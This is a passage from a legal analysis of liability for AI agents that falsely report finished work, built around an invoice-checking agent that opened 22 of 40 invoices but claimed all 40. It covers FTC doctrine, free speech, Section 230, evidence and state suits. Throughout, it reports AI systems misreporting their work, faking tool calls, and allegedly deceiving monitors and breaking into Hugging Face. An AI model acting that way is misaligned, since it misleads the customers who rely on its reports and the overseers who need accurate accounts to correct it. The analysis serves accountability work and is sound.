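The company that sells the specialist is probably more exposed than an ordinary developer, because its product made the original false statement. Although Ferguson took a narrow view of the means and instrumentalities doctrine, he accepted that it covers a supplier whose false statement another business repeats to consumers. One of his examples was Regina, a supplier that gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they passed on to shoppers. He also quoted the FTC's position in a case involving Shell Oil that the originator is liable if it had "reason to expect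 that consumers may possibly be deceived".

A false report of completed work fits this pattern better than Rytr's drafts did. A company that sells an agent for use by other companies' agents can expect the agent's reports to reach those companies' customers. But the established cases concern price lists and sales material that people wrote for other people to use. In the invoice example, one program sent a message to another, and no person read it until the firm's agent had reworded it. A court would first have to accept that such a message is a representation by the company that sold the specialist agent.

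The seller's technical documentation could settle that point. If the company uses it to tell customers that a reply marked "complete" means the agent has opened every file, the accounting firm's engineers would have relied on the company's claim when they built their own product. A false "complete" would show that the documentation was wrong.

If the same company supplies both agents, as when a main agent delegates files to helpers inside one product, it can't escape liability because one agent merely relayed the other's false report.

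### What contracts can and cannot shift

The accounting firm and the developer can decide by contract which of them ultimately bears a loss. The developer might promise that the agent's reports will match its logs and agree to reimburse the firm if they don't. Or the contract might cap the developer's liability and require someone at the firm to check every report. If the shop owner recovered the $3,000 from the firm, these terms would determine how much of it the firm could get back from the developer. A small firm renting a model from a large developer may have little say in the terms.

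The contract would not bind the shop owner, who never signed it, or the FTC. Goodman's agreements with the salesmen called them independent contractors, but the court disregarded the label. In the call-centre case, the contracts helped to establish liability because they authorised the call centres to sell in the companies' names. The firm also cannot transfer its duty to obey an order. If the FTC ordered it to stop displaying unconfirmed claims of completed work, it would have to stop, even if the developer paid the firm's legal bills.

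A contract clause that protects the developer in a dispute with the firm could hurt the developer in an FTC case. Suppose the clause requires the firm to compare every report with the log. The developer could use it to make the firm bear the loss, but the FTC could cite it as evidence that the developer had reason to know the reports might be false.

The accounting firm's terms with the shop owner are a separate matter. FBT Gibbons recommends that companies ask customers to accept terms saying that a chatbot's statements are not enforceable without a human representative's consent. Such a term might help Mack's landlord, because that dispute is about whether a promise is binding. It would help the accounting firm less, because the shop owner is complaining that the statement "I checked all 40 invoices" was false, not trying to enforce it.

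Air Canada also relied on contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so *Moffatt* leaves open whether clear terms would have protected it. *Standard Distributors* suggests they might not. The company's written contract in that case stated the actual facts of the sale, and its salesmen had instructions to have customers read it before signing, but the Second Circuit held that this was not decisive. Accurate terms might still weaken a private claim that depends on whether the customer's reliance was reasonable.

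The table applies only if the message was misleading and material. It does not cover defences such as free speech and Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from some claims over other people's content.

| Version of the example | Company exposed | Theory | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells the agent directly | Developer | Deception through its own product's message | Well supported by analogy, but no ruling on a false action report |
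| Accounting firm offers the agent under its own name | Accounting firm | Deception, by analogy with the rule about salespeople | Settled for salespeople, untested for software |
| Accounting firm offers the agent under its own name | Accounting firm | Negligent misrepresentation, in a private suit | Succeeded against a chatbot's operator in one Canadian small-claims case |
| Accounting firm offers the agent under its own name | Developer | Means and instrumentalities | Established doctrine, but doubtful here after Rytr unless the developer knew or had reason to know of the deception |
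| Accounting firm offers the agent under its own name | Developer | Deception of the accounting firm | Settled if the developer's advertising was false, untested if only the agent's reports were |
| One agent repeats another's false report | Accounting firm | Deception, even if the firm did not know | Settled that ignorance is no defence, untested for software that repeats a false report |
| One agent repeats another's false report | Seller of the specialist agent | Means and instrumentalities, as the originator of the false statement | Established for price lists and marketing material, untested for messages between programs |

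## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

A company facing a claim over its AI agent's statement "I checked all 40 invoices" has two defences that could end the case before anyone examines its test results or transcripts. It could argue that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, protects that statement. Or it could rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the immunity for online platforms.

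### Whether the message is commercial speech

The First Amendment gives commercial speech, mostly advertising, less protection than other speech. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Central Hudson* (1980), misleading commercial speech has no protection. A free speech defence would therefore not help a company that falsely advertised its invoice checker.

The agent's message is harder to classify. The Court usually describes commercial speech as speech that proposes a transaction, and "I checked all 40 invoices" doesn't propose one. But in *Bolger* (1983), a case about pamphlets on contraceptives, the Court considered whether the material was an advertisement, whether it referred to a specific product and whether the sender had an economic motive, and said that not all three were required. The agent's message isn't an advertisement, but it describes a service that the company provides to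 the owner for money.

Tenant screening is a closer comparison. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points out that the FTC has enforced the Fair Credit Reporting Act against RealPage and RentGrow, whose automated tools gave landlords inaccurate reports on applicants. Courts have repeatedly upheld that act as a regulation of commercial speech. A screening report resembles the agent's message because the customer pays for the report itself. The comparison is imperfect because neither of the two decisions the ACLU cites was about accuracy (one concerned marketing lists and the other old criminal charges), and because Congress wrote specific duties for credit reporting that Section 5 lacks.

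An enforcer could also treat the message as part of performing a paid service. The company would respond that in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. But the Court left malpractice law in place, and a bookkeeper who falsely told a client that the books had been checked could not expect a free speech defence to defeat a claim.

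If a court instead treated the message as ordinary expression, an enforcer could not defeat the free speech defence merely by showing from the log that the message was false. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, relies on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) in its comment on the FTC's draft statement. Alvarez had falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Anyone could have checked the claim, but the Supreme Court still struck down the law that made the lie a crime.

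Alvarez wasn't selling anything, however, and the main opinion accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or commit fraud. The fraud exception may not help much here, because perhaps nobody at the company knew the agent had skipped 18 invoices. An enforcer relying on Section 5 therefore needs the court to treat the message as commercial speech or as part of the service. A court probably would, since the message goes only to the customer and concerns only the work the customer bought.

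### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage son, who had allegedly fallen in love with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims.

The companies had compared the chatbot's output to video games and other protected media. According to Courthouse News, Conway replied that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive it, as the Free Speech Center at MTSU reports.

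Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the first point plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the harder question is who the speaker was. By relying on users' rights, the companies avoided claiming to have published the text themselves, which might have hurt them in a defamation case. Garcia's lawyers argued that speech needs a person who means something by it. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited a case with a footnote about a supposedly talking cat, and the company dismissed the case as irrelevant to listeners' rights.

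The invoice company would face the same difficulty, because it could hardly deny that the message was its own statement and then claim it as its own expression. It could rely instead on its customers' right to receive the output, but that right is of little use to a shop owner when the output is a false report.

Garcia's claim under Florida's UDAP law also survived, and this part of the ruling is closer to the invoice example. As Goldman describes it, the claim rested partly on characters that "insist they are real people" and on others labelled as therapists. A chatbot that claims to be human is making a false statement about itself, in conversation rather than in an advertisement. Goldman objects that such statements were part of the entertainment, not marketing. That is reasonable for a fictional character that stays in role, but customers don't buy an invoice checker for entertainment.

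The ruling has limited authority because Conway decided only whether the case could continue. The free speech group FIRE argued for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), warning that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades. But the parties settled, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida closed the case in January 2026 (*Order*, 2026).

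Later cases have not settled the question. The ACLU cites decisions from California in 2025 and Hawaii in 2026 that protected AI-generated political speech, but the people in those cases used AI to express their own views. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over statements by Google's chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge applied ordinary defamation law and left the novel issues for later. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which the parties were still disputing the First Amendment defence in autumn 2026.

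### Objections to the FTC judging accuracy

Even if chatbot output is speech, the FTC can pursue some false statements. The extent of that power was a central dispute in the comments on the agency's draft statement in July 2026.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF object most strongly to the draft policy. Their *Comments* (2026) compare it to an agency announcing that newspapers promise to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups consider "accuracy" incoherent as a standard for a language model as a whole, because developers have to make choices in training and there is no neutral version to return to. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science. They also argue that the draft's vagueness would push companies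 to censor their models in advance, and that its disclaimers would force companies to profess beliefs about contested subjects.

ICLE compares an AI company's choices to the social media platforms' choices that the Supreme Court treated as protected editorial judgment in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It adds that the FTC would have to decide whether a potentially vast number of answers are true. The ACLU also relies on *Moody*, and R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns against using Section 5 as a "blank check" for policing algorithmic speech. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

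These are good reasons to keep the FTC from deciding whether an answer about history is ideologically distorted. They are much weaker against a claim that the agent opened 22 invoices and reported 40, because an enforcer could prove that from the log without taking an official side on any contested question. The three groups accept that the FTC can pursue "specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries", and the shop owner's $3,000 loss fits that description well.

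But the same groups say that Section 5 covers claims about products and not "the content of expressive products". ICLE likewise accepts deception cases over advertising and marketing. Taken literally, this distinction would put the agent's message outside Section 5 because it is the product's output, even though it is also a claim about what the product did. The commenters were writing mainly about chatbots that answer questions, and do not discuss false reports of completed work. A court would do better to consider what the message is about than whether a model wrote it, since the dangers the commenters describe come from officials ruling on opinions and disputed facts.

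ICLE's objection to unfairness claims is harder to answer. ICLE argues that if the FTC treats inaccurate output as the consumer injury, it is punishing false speech as such, which *Alvarez* forbids unless a recognised exception applies. An enforcer could reply that the injury is the lost money and that the unfair practice is the company's decision to hide the log or skip an inexpensive check. This only partly answers the objection, because the owner lost the money by believing the system's false report.

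The defence would also be stronger for claims that are harder to check. For example, "I consulted the most reliable studies" is partly a judgment about which studies are reliable, and an agency that called it false might have to take a position on that question.

An order to display "22 of 40 invoices opened" would raise a separate free speech issue, because it would compel the company to speak. The Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985) generally allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial speech, and a file count seems to qualify. The three groups suggest that even a rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a model, might survive, partly because the prompts already exist. That reason would also apply to the tool log, which already exists.

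### Section 230

Section 230 prevents a court from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Reason gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the user who wrote it is responsible and Meta isn't. The protection depends on who produced the content, and a company is itself a content provider if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

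The shop owner asked for a check, but the company's own model wrote "I checked all 40 invoices". An article in the Daily Journal argues that generating text makes an AI company a content creator, so Section 230's immunity for other people's content doesn't cover it. The article argues that the separate protection for moderating content doesn't fit either, since it also assumes that the content came from someone else. Section 230 wouldn't protect the company from liability for a false advertisement, because the company wrote the advertisement itself.

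The company's best argument is that it supplies only a neutral tool, because the model recombines patterns from other people's text in response to a user's request. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as possible, and noted that some courts had protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Against the recombination argument, the Daily Journal article cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also rearrange words they have encountered and are still liable for defamation.

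The neutral-tool argument is especially weak for a false action report. A chatbot that repeats a rumour may have found it on a website, but the agent's claim that it had opened these 40 invoices did not come from any website or user. The argument would be much stronger if the agent had merely repeated a false late fee that a supplier had printed on an invoice.

The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal case in California. The plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to produce text and images for fraudulent investment advertisements. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He reasoned that the scammers had inspired the wording but that it was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman (2026), *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he applied Section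 230 to a claim that Meta's algorithms had merely spread scammers' advertisements. The invoice company's position is weaker than Meta's was in *Bouck*, because its customer supplied no part of the false claim.

*Bouck* is still weak authority. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact. In June, Seeborg dismissed the case under securities law. According to Crowell, an earlier decision from the same district, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), found that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content. But the invoice agent writes its own message instead of moderating other people's posts.

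As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text written by a company's own model. Character Technologies did not raise the defence in *Garcia*. Three teenagers are suing xAI over sexual images allegedly made with its Grok chatbot. Miller suggests in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) that their case could test the law's boundaries. Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson think courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of AI cases (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

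The two defences may also weaken each other when a company raises both. The company claims editorial freedom by saying that the output is its own expression, but it claims Section 230 immunity by saying that someone else provided the information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that Section 230 does not cover a feed that is the platform's own expression. Quinn Emanuel notes that other courts have rejected this approach, including a New York appeals court in 2025.

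The Section 230 defence now ends fewer cases early, at least in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit. In August 2026 that court held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects the defence. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) explains that the court treated the law as a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive cases. An AI company could have to hand over transcripts and test results before an appeals court considers the defence.

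### When a deployer shows another company's output

An accounting firm that rents its AI agent from a developer has a better Section 230 argument than the developer. The firm can say that the developer's model wrote the message, so the information came from "another information content provider". If that argument succeeded, it would protect the firm by identifying the developer as the responsible party.

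More than one company can be responsible for the same content, which makes the firm's defence harder. The firm probably wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the invoices and decided which messages clients would see. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case in which the court treated the data broker LiveRamp as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the files on people that it offered for sale. An accounting firm that told its agent to report every task as complete would likewise have helped create the false report, but it would have a more plausible defence if it had passed on the developer's text unchanged.

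Even then, an enforcer could argue that the claim concerns the firm's own conduct. The firm sold invoice checks in its own name, and the client received an incomplete check along with a report that it was complete. A website that only lists other companies' agents, under those companies' names, would be much closer to the kind of service Congress wrote Section 230 to protect.

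## Proving a case and what enforcers can obtain

The shop owner has the message "I checked all 40 invoices", and the company has the transcript showing it is false. Without the transcript, the owner can prove that the agent missed a duplicate, but that is equally consistent with an honest mistake.

The owner may have some independent evidence. If the agent fetched the invoices from the owner's online storage, the storage provider's log might show only 22 downloads, which would be almost as strong evidence as the transcript. But a log of 40 downloads would not prove the message true, because the harness might have fetched every file and passed only 22 to the model.

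### What an investigator would ask for

The FTC and state attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before they sue. In a case about false action reports, they would most want the session logs (the customer's request, each tool call and its result, and the closing message). They should ask for the harness's log and not just the model's account of its calls, since agents have sometimes faked tool calls. They would also need the company's instructions to the agent and the model version used in each session, because a later version may behave differently when an expert reruns the task.

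Internal test results would show when and how often the company had seen the problem. Complaints and refund requests would identify customers who lost money, but not those who believed the system's false report and so had no reason to complain. Design records would show whether managers had rejected a cheap fix.

Getting these records can be slow. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

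The same dispute shows why public documents are a poor substitute. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). If a company's system card were similarly incomplete about false reports by its AI system, an enforcer who relied on it would underestimate the problem.

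The company may also have deleted the logs. If it routinely deletes them after 30 days, the evidence could be gone before the shop owner notices the second payment. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it already expects a lawsuit, but routine deletion before then is usually lawful.

### From one false report to a practice

One transcript proves only one false report, so to show a practice, an investigator could draw sessions at random and compare each closing message with the log. Suppose the company's agent carried out 200,000 invoice checks in a year, and a random sample of 400 contains 40 false claims of a complete check. The sample rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between about 7% and 13%, or 14,000 to 26,000 false reports over the year. That is far too many to be an isolated mistake.

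The investigator, not the company, should draw the sample of sessions. Sessions that led to complaints would exaggerate the rate of false reports, and sessions the company picked might hide it. In a related analysis of AI agent evaluations, *ClaimReceipt* (2026) found that a transcript and a recorded outcome were not enough to settle any of 12 claims about evaluation results, partly because they left out how the test was run and which cases it covered. Likewise, a set of transcripts that all show false reports can't be used to estimate the rate unless someone can show how the set was selected.

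An enforcer might not need a precise rate, since the court decided *Standard Distributors*, the encyclopedia case, without one. But a sample would help show how many customers the practice affected, which matters for unfairness and for the size of any penalty.

Benchmarks can support the case, but the sample is still necessary. OverclaimBench is good evidence that certain models tend to overclaim on long reviews, that software can detect the overclaiming, and that any company selling those models could have known about it by the date of publication. It doesn't prove what happened to the shop owner, or how often a product with its own instructions and shorter tasks makes false reports.

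Investigators could get better evidence by testing the product itself. They could buy an ordinary subscription, ask for a check of 40 invoices, and keep the files on a server that records each request. This would test the agent that customers use, without needing the company's cooperation. But if the company had changed the model since the owner's loss, the test would be weak evidence of how the agent behaved then.

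### Linking each claim to its evidence

Counting opened invoices is simple, but an agent's report on a large software project may contain dozens of claims that rest on hundreds of steps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that traces such claims back to the work behind them. The system runs alongside the agent and does not rely on the agent's own account of its work.

The system first copies the transcript unchanged and sorts its entries into messages, tool calls, results and other records. An AI model then groups related records, so that a command and its output become one item, and groups those items into phases such as inspecting files, doing the work and validating it. Finally, the model adds labelled links showing, for example, that an action produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a piece of evidence supports a claim. A reviewer can follow these links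 from a sentence in the closing message back to the original records.

The invoice agent's claim "I checked all 40 invoices" should link to 22 file reads, with no link for the other 18 invoices, so that an investigator could see the gap without reading the whole log.

Kim and colleagues tried the system on two sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, the agent added a function to a software library, ran tests that passed, and only afterwards found that the function did not handle missing data. It then added a fix and another test. The agent's final status reported one passing test run, but the links showed which test covered which part of the function. The links could help in a dispute over an agent's claim that "all tests passed", which may be true but misleading about how much the tests covered.

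The links are weaker evidence than the transcript. Software extracts the basic records by fixed rules, but the AI model's groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend treating them as an aid to review. Two case studies give no error rate. An expert witness could use the system to find the relevant entries, but should rely on the entries in court.

Automatic checking of claims is even less reliable when the evidence is text rather than a count. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) had an AI agent judge whether evidence supported 2,335 claims, mostly about science, climate and public affairs. It classified 67.6% correctly. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, but also 295 of the 900 that were properly supported. These error rates may not carry over to claims about an agent's own work,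 which the study didn't test, but they are still a reason not to treat an AI judge's verdict as proof of deception.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC may already be collecting some of this evidence. On September 30, 2026, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face.

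Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and details of privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. The agency confirmed to CBS News that it was looking into potential consumer protection violations but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

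The text of the demands does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the FTC has asked how often the companies' models falsely claim to have finished work, or whether it is considering deception, unfairness or both. The FTC requested marketing materials, which suggests it is interested in what the companies promised. That would fit its earlier AI cases. Documents about safety incidents could lead investigators to transcripts in which agents misreported their actions, but an investigation of hacking could easily end without addressing false reports to customers.

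### What the states have alleged

In mid-October 2026, eight states took action against OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (International Business Times, 2026) lists them: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to warn about ChatGPT or restrict it amid reports that the chatbot had given false medical advice and encouraged self-harm. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho and Montana allege that OpenAI made misleading statements about the product's safety.

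In these accounts, ChatGPT's false answers are a danger that OpenAI failed to control or disclose, and the deception is in the company's statements about its product. Neither account mentions a claim based on a chatbot's false report of its own work.

California's suit, filed on November 16, also focuses on the company's assurances. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored its experiments. In a passage quoted by Boone, he says that its models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The models allegedly misrepresented their actions to OpenAI's own monitors, and Bonta uses this as evidence that the company's promises were untrue. A shop owner would need a court to accept that the model's statement to a customer can itself be the deceptive act.

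Florida came closer to that argument in an earlier suit against OpenAI, filed on June 1, 2026. The state attorney general's complaint alleges several deceptive representations. Most are about safety and ability, but one is that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics "through its use of first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". Florida is treating words that ChatGPT produces in conversation as representations by the company. If a court agreed, the owner could argue that "I checked all 40 invoices" is a representation by the company too. OpenAI could answer that it designed the conversational style, which applies to every user, but did not design any particular false count.

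The Florida complaint also contains what looks like a false action report. According to the complaint, Allan Brooks came to believe over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT allegedly told him that his theory could be used to search radio signals from space for aliens, and that it had already found some. It also allegedly told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. He later learned that ChatGPT had made everything up.

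If ChatGPT never analysed any signals, its claim to have found aliens in them was a false report of work. The subscription also gives the story a commercial element that the invoice example lacks. But Florida uses Brooks's story mainly to show the harm done by a sycophantic design, and its list of deceptive representations does not include the claim about the signals. The list is not exhaustive, and the deception count incorporates the story by reference, so the state could still argue that the claim was deceptive. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

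In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general sent a letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warning them about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined delusional outputs to include any that are false or likely to mislead the user, and said that such outputs might break existing state laws. They asked for safety tests, independent audits and a way to notify users who had received harmful outputs. Read literally, the definition covers the message about the invoices. But the attorneys general were responding to deaths and mental health crises, and their letter is not legally binding.

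In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over claims about its product's accuracy. Pieces sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what any such measure means and how the company calculates it, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

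If a company advertised an invoice agent with a "false completion rate" of 1%, that term would let customers learn whether the figure was a share of all tasks or only of unfinished ones, and how long the test tasks were. It would not stop the agent from telling a customer that it had checked invoices it never opened. Like the FTC's Workado case, *Pieces* was about the advertised error rate rather than individual errors.

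### Refunds and private suits

Before 2021, the FTC often obtained refunds by suing directly in federal court. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision the agency had used, allows injunctions but not refunds. The FTC lost an award of about $1.3 billion against a payday lending business. Office Depot's $25 million settlement and the refunds in *InterBill* predate this decision, so they are a poor guide to what the agency could now win at trial.

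The FTC can still seek refunds after issuing its own final order if it meets the knowledge test described earlier, but the *Intuit* decision makes this harder in deceptive advertising cases. It can also seek refunds directly when a company breaks an FTC rule. The 2024 case against Restoro and Reimage included alleged violations of the Telemarketing Sales Rule. Without such a rule for AI agents' reports, the FTC could realistically win an injunction in the invoice case, but customers would probably get money only if the company agreed to pay in a settlement.

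A company that signs a settlement risks larger penalties for later false reports. Its first false report might bring no penalty, but breaking a final FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, so a thousand false reports after an order could expose the company to more than $50 million.

*AMG* does not limit what states can obtain under their own laws. Florida is asking for damages, refunds, repayment of profits and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under its statute, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida also wants court orders that would, among other things, ban OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and limit its collection of children's data, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The eight states that acted in October also want both penalties and court-ordered safeguards,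 according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

State cases can lead to very large payments. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta settled over children's safety for $18 billion before the October suits. A settlement over duplicate invoices would presumably be far smaller, because the injuries are less serious.

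The shop owner could also sue under a state UDAP law that covers small businesses, most obviously to recover the $3,000. Some states also allow extra damages or make the losing company pay the owner's lawyer. Without either, the case would hardly be worth bringing, because hiring an expert to analyse the transcript could cost more than the owner lost.

A class action would spread that cost over many customers. The company would object that each customer received a different message, relied on it differently and lost a different amount. The customers could partly answer this by using software to identify everyone who was told a check was complete when the logs show it was not. Working out who lost money would take more effort. The company's terms may also require customers to take their claims individually to a private arbitrator, and American courts generally enforce such terms. These terms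 would not prevent the FTC or a state from suing, since neither agreed to them.

### How many violations

California can seek a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, and Rijo reports that the state is seeking that penalty from each of the two OpenAI companies it has sued. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation.

The invented company in the earlier example has 200,000 customers, and in one year 20,000 of them receive false claims that a check was complete. Suppose that all the customers are in California, each of the 20,000 receives three such claims, and the company uses one model throughout.

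| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each release of a model that overclaims | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each customer who received a false report | 20,000 | $50 million |
| Each false report | 60,000 | $150 million |
| Each customer who saw a false advertisement | 200,000 | $500 million |

The company would argue that it committed only one violation because it made one decision, to release the model. That would make the penalty meaningless, and California courts have not usually counted violations this way. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), another case about encyclopedia salespeople, the state's Supreme Court counted the people who heard the misrepresentations, not the number of false statements made to each. Under that approach, the maximum penalty is $50 million.

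In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court let the state count violations by the number of misleading communications. It upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, for brochures and other materials about pelvic mesh implants. It removed about $42 million for sales conversations because the state had no evidence of what the salespeople had said. If an AI company keeps its logs, a state would not have that difficulty, because the logs record every word the company's agent wrote.

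These are maximum figures, and a judge can set a much lower penalty after considering how serious and persistent the violations were, whether they were wilful, and what the company can afford. If customers had lost a total of $300,000, a penalty of $150 million would look excessive. A judge might still want the penalty to exceed what the company saved by not comparing its agent's reports with the logs.

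What counts as one violation matters just as much in California's own case. Counting the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents would give a maximum penalty of about $200,000 per company, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The maximum could reach billions if each person misled by its assurances counted as a violation, since a million Californians would bring it to $2.5 billion.

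### What an order could require

A well-drafted order may help customers who keep using the agent more than a penalty would. Under *LabMD*, the order would have to be specific. Three requirements would address most of the problem in the invoice example.

The company would have to keep a log, for perhaps a year, written by the harness and listing each file the customer supplied, the parts of it that reached the model, and the closing message. It should let customers see their own logs. Keeping full copies of everyone's invoices would create a privacy risk, so the order could allow the company to delete the contents sooner and keep only the list. Investigators could then confirm how many invoices the agent opened, but not whether it misread one.

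The company would also have to compare each claim of complete work with the log before the customer sees it. If the agent wrote "I checked all 40 invoices" and the log showed 22, the software would have to correct the message or send the agent back to finish. The order should count a file as checked only if every page reached the model. For claims that software can't verify by counting, such as having checked a proof line by line, the company could have human reviewers test random samples. An order that relied on an AI judge to block every doubtful claim could suppress many true ones, given the error rates that Chen and colleagues found.

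The order should also require the company to disclose unfinished work beside the result, in words such as "22 of 40 invoices opened". If the order only banned false claims, the company could instruct its agent never to mention how much it had read, and "I found no duplicates" would then mislead the owner by omission.

The company should also have to notify past customers. It could search its logs for false claims of complete work, tell the customers who received them which files the agent had skipped, and offer to finish the job for free. The shop owner might then find the duplicate in time to ask the supplier for a refund. This would work only if the company still had the logs, so an enforcer should ask it to stop deleting them at the start of an investigation.

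## How the question comes out under European, British and Australian law

A shop owner in Dublin or Leeds who received the message "I checked all 40 invoices" would probably fall outside the main consumer statute, because European and British law generally define a consumer as someone buying for private purposes. Australian law would protect a shop owner in Sydney. To illustrate the European and British rules, suppose instead that a homeowner gives the same agent 40 bills from builders and suppliers after a kitchen renovation. The agent opens 22 but reports that it checked all 40, and the homeowner pays one bill twice.

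### The EU directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets rules that every EU country must write into its own law. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it gives false information, or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, about one of a list of subjects. It must also be likely to cause "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". The list includes a service's main characteristics, among them its "execution", which covers the number of bills the agent opened. The list also includes the results of "tests or checks" carried out on the product, such as a crash test of a child's car seat, but not checks that the product itself performs.

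The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this test to a small customer service mistake in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable television subscriber, Mr Szabó, asked which period his last bill covered so that he could cancel at the end of that period. The company gave him the wrong date, and he had to pay two providers for the same few days, at a cost of 5,243 forints (about €20). The consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints. A Budapest court set the fine aside because this was one clerical error affecting one customer, the company had not meant to mislead him, and he could have found the right date elsewhere.

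The CJEU disagreed and ruled that wrong information of this kind is a misleading practice "even though that information concerned only one single consumer", as quoted in IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer* (2015). The law firm Freeths says in *Can a single act constitute a misleading commercial practice?* (2015) that the alleged lack of intent and the small cost made no difference.

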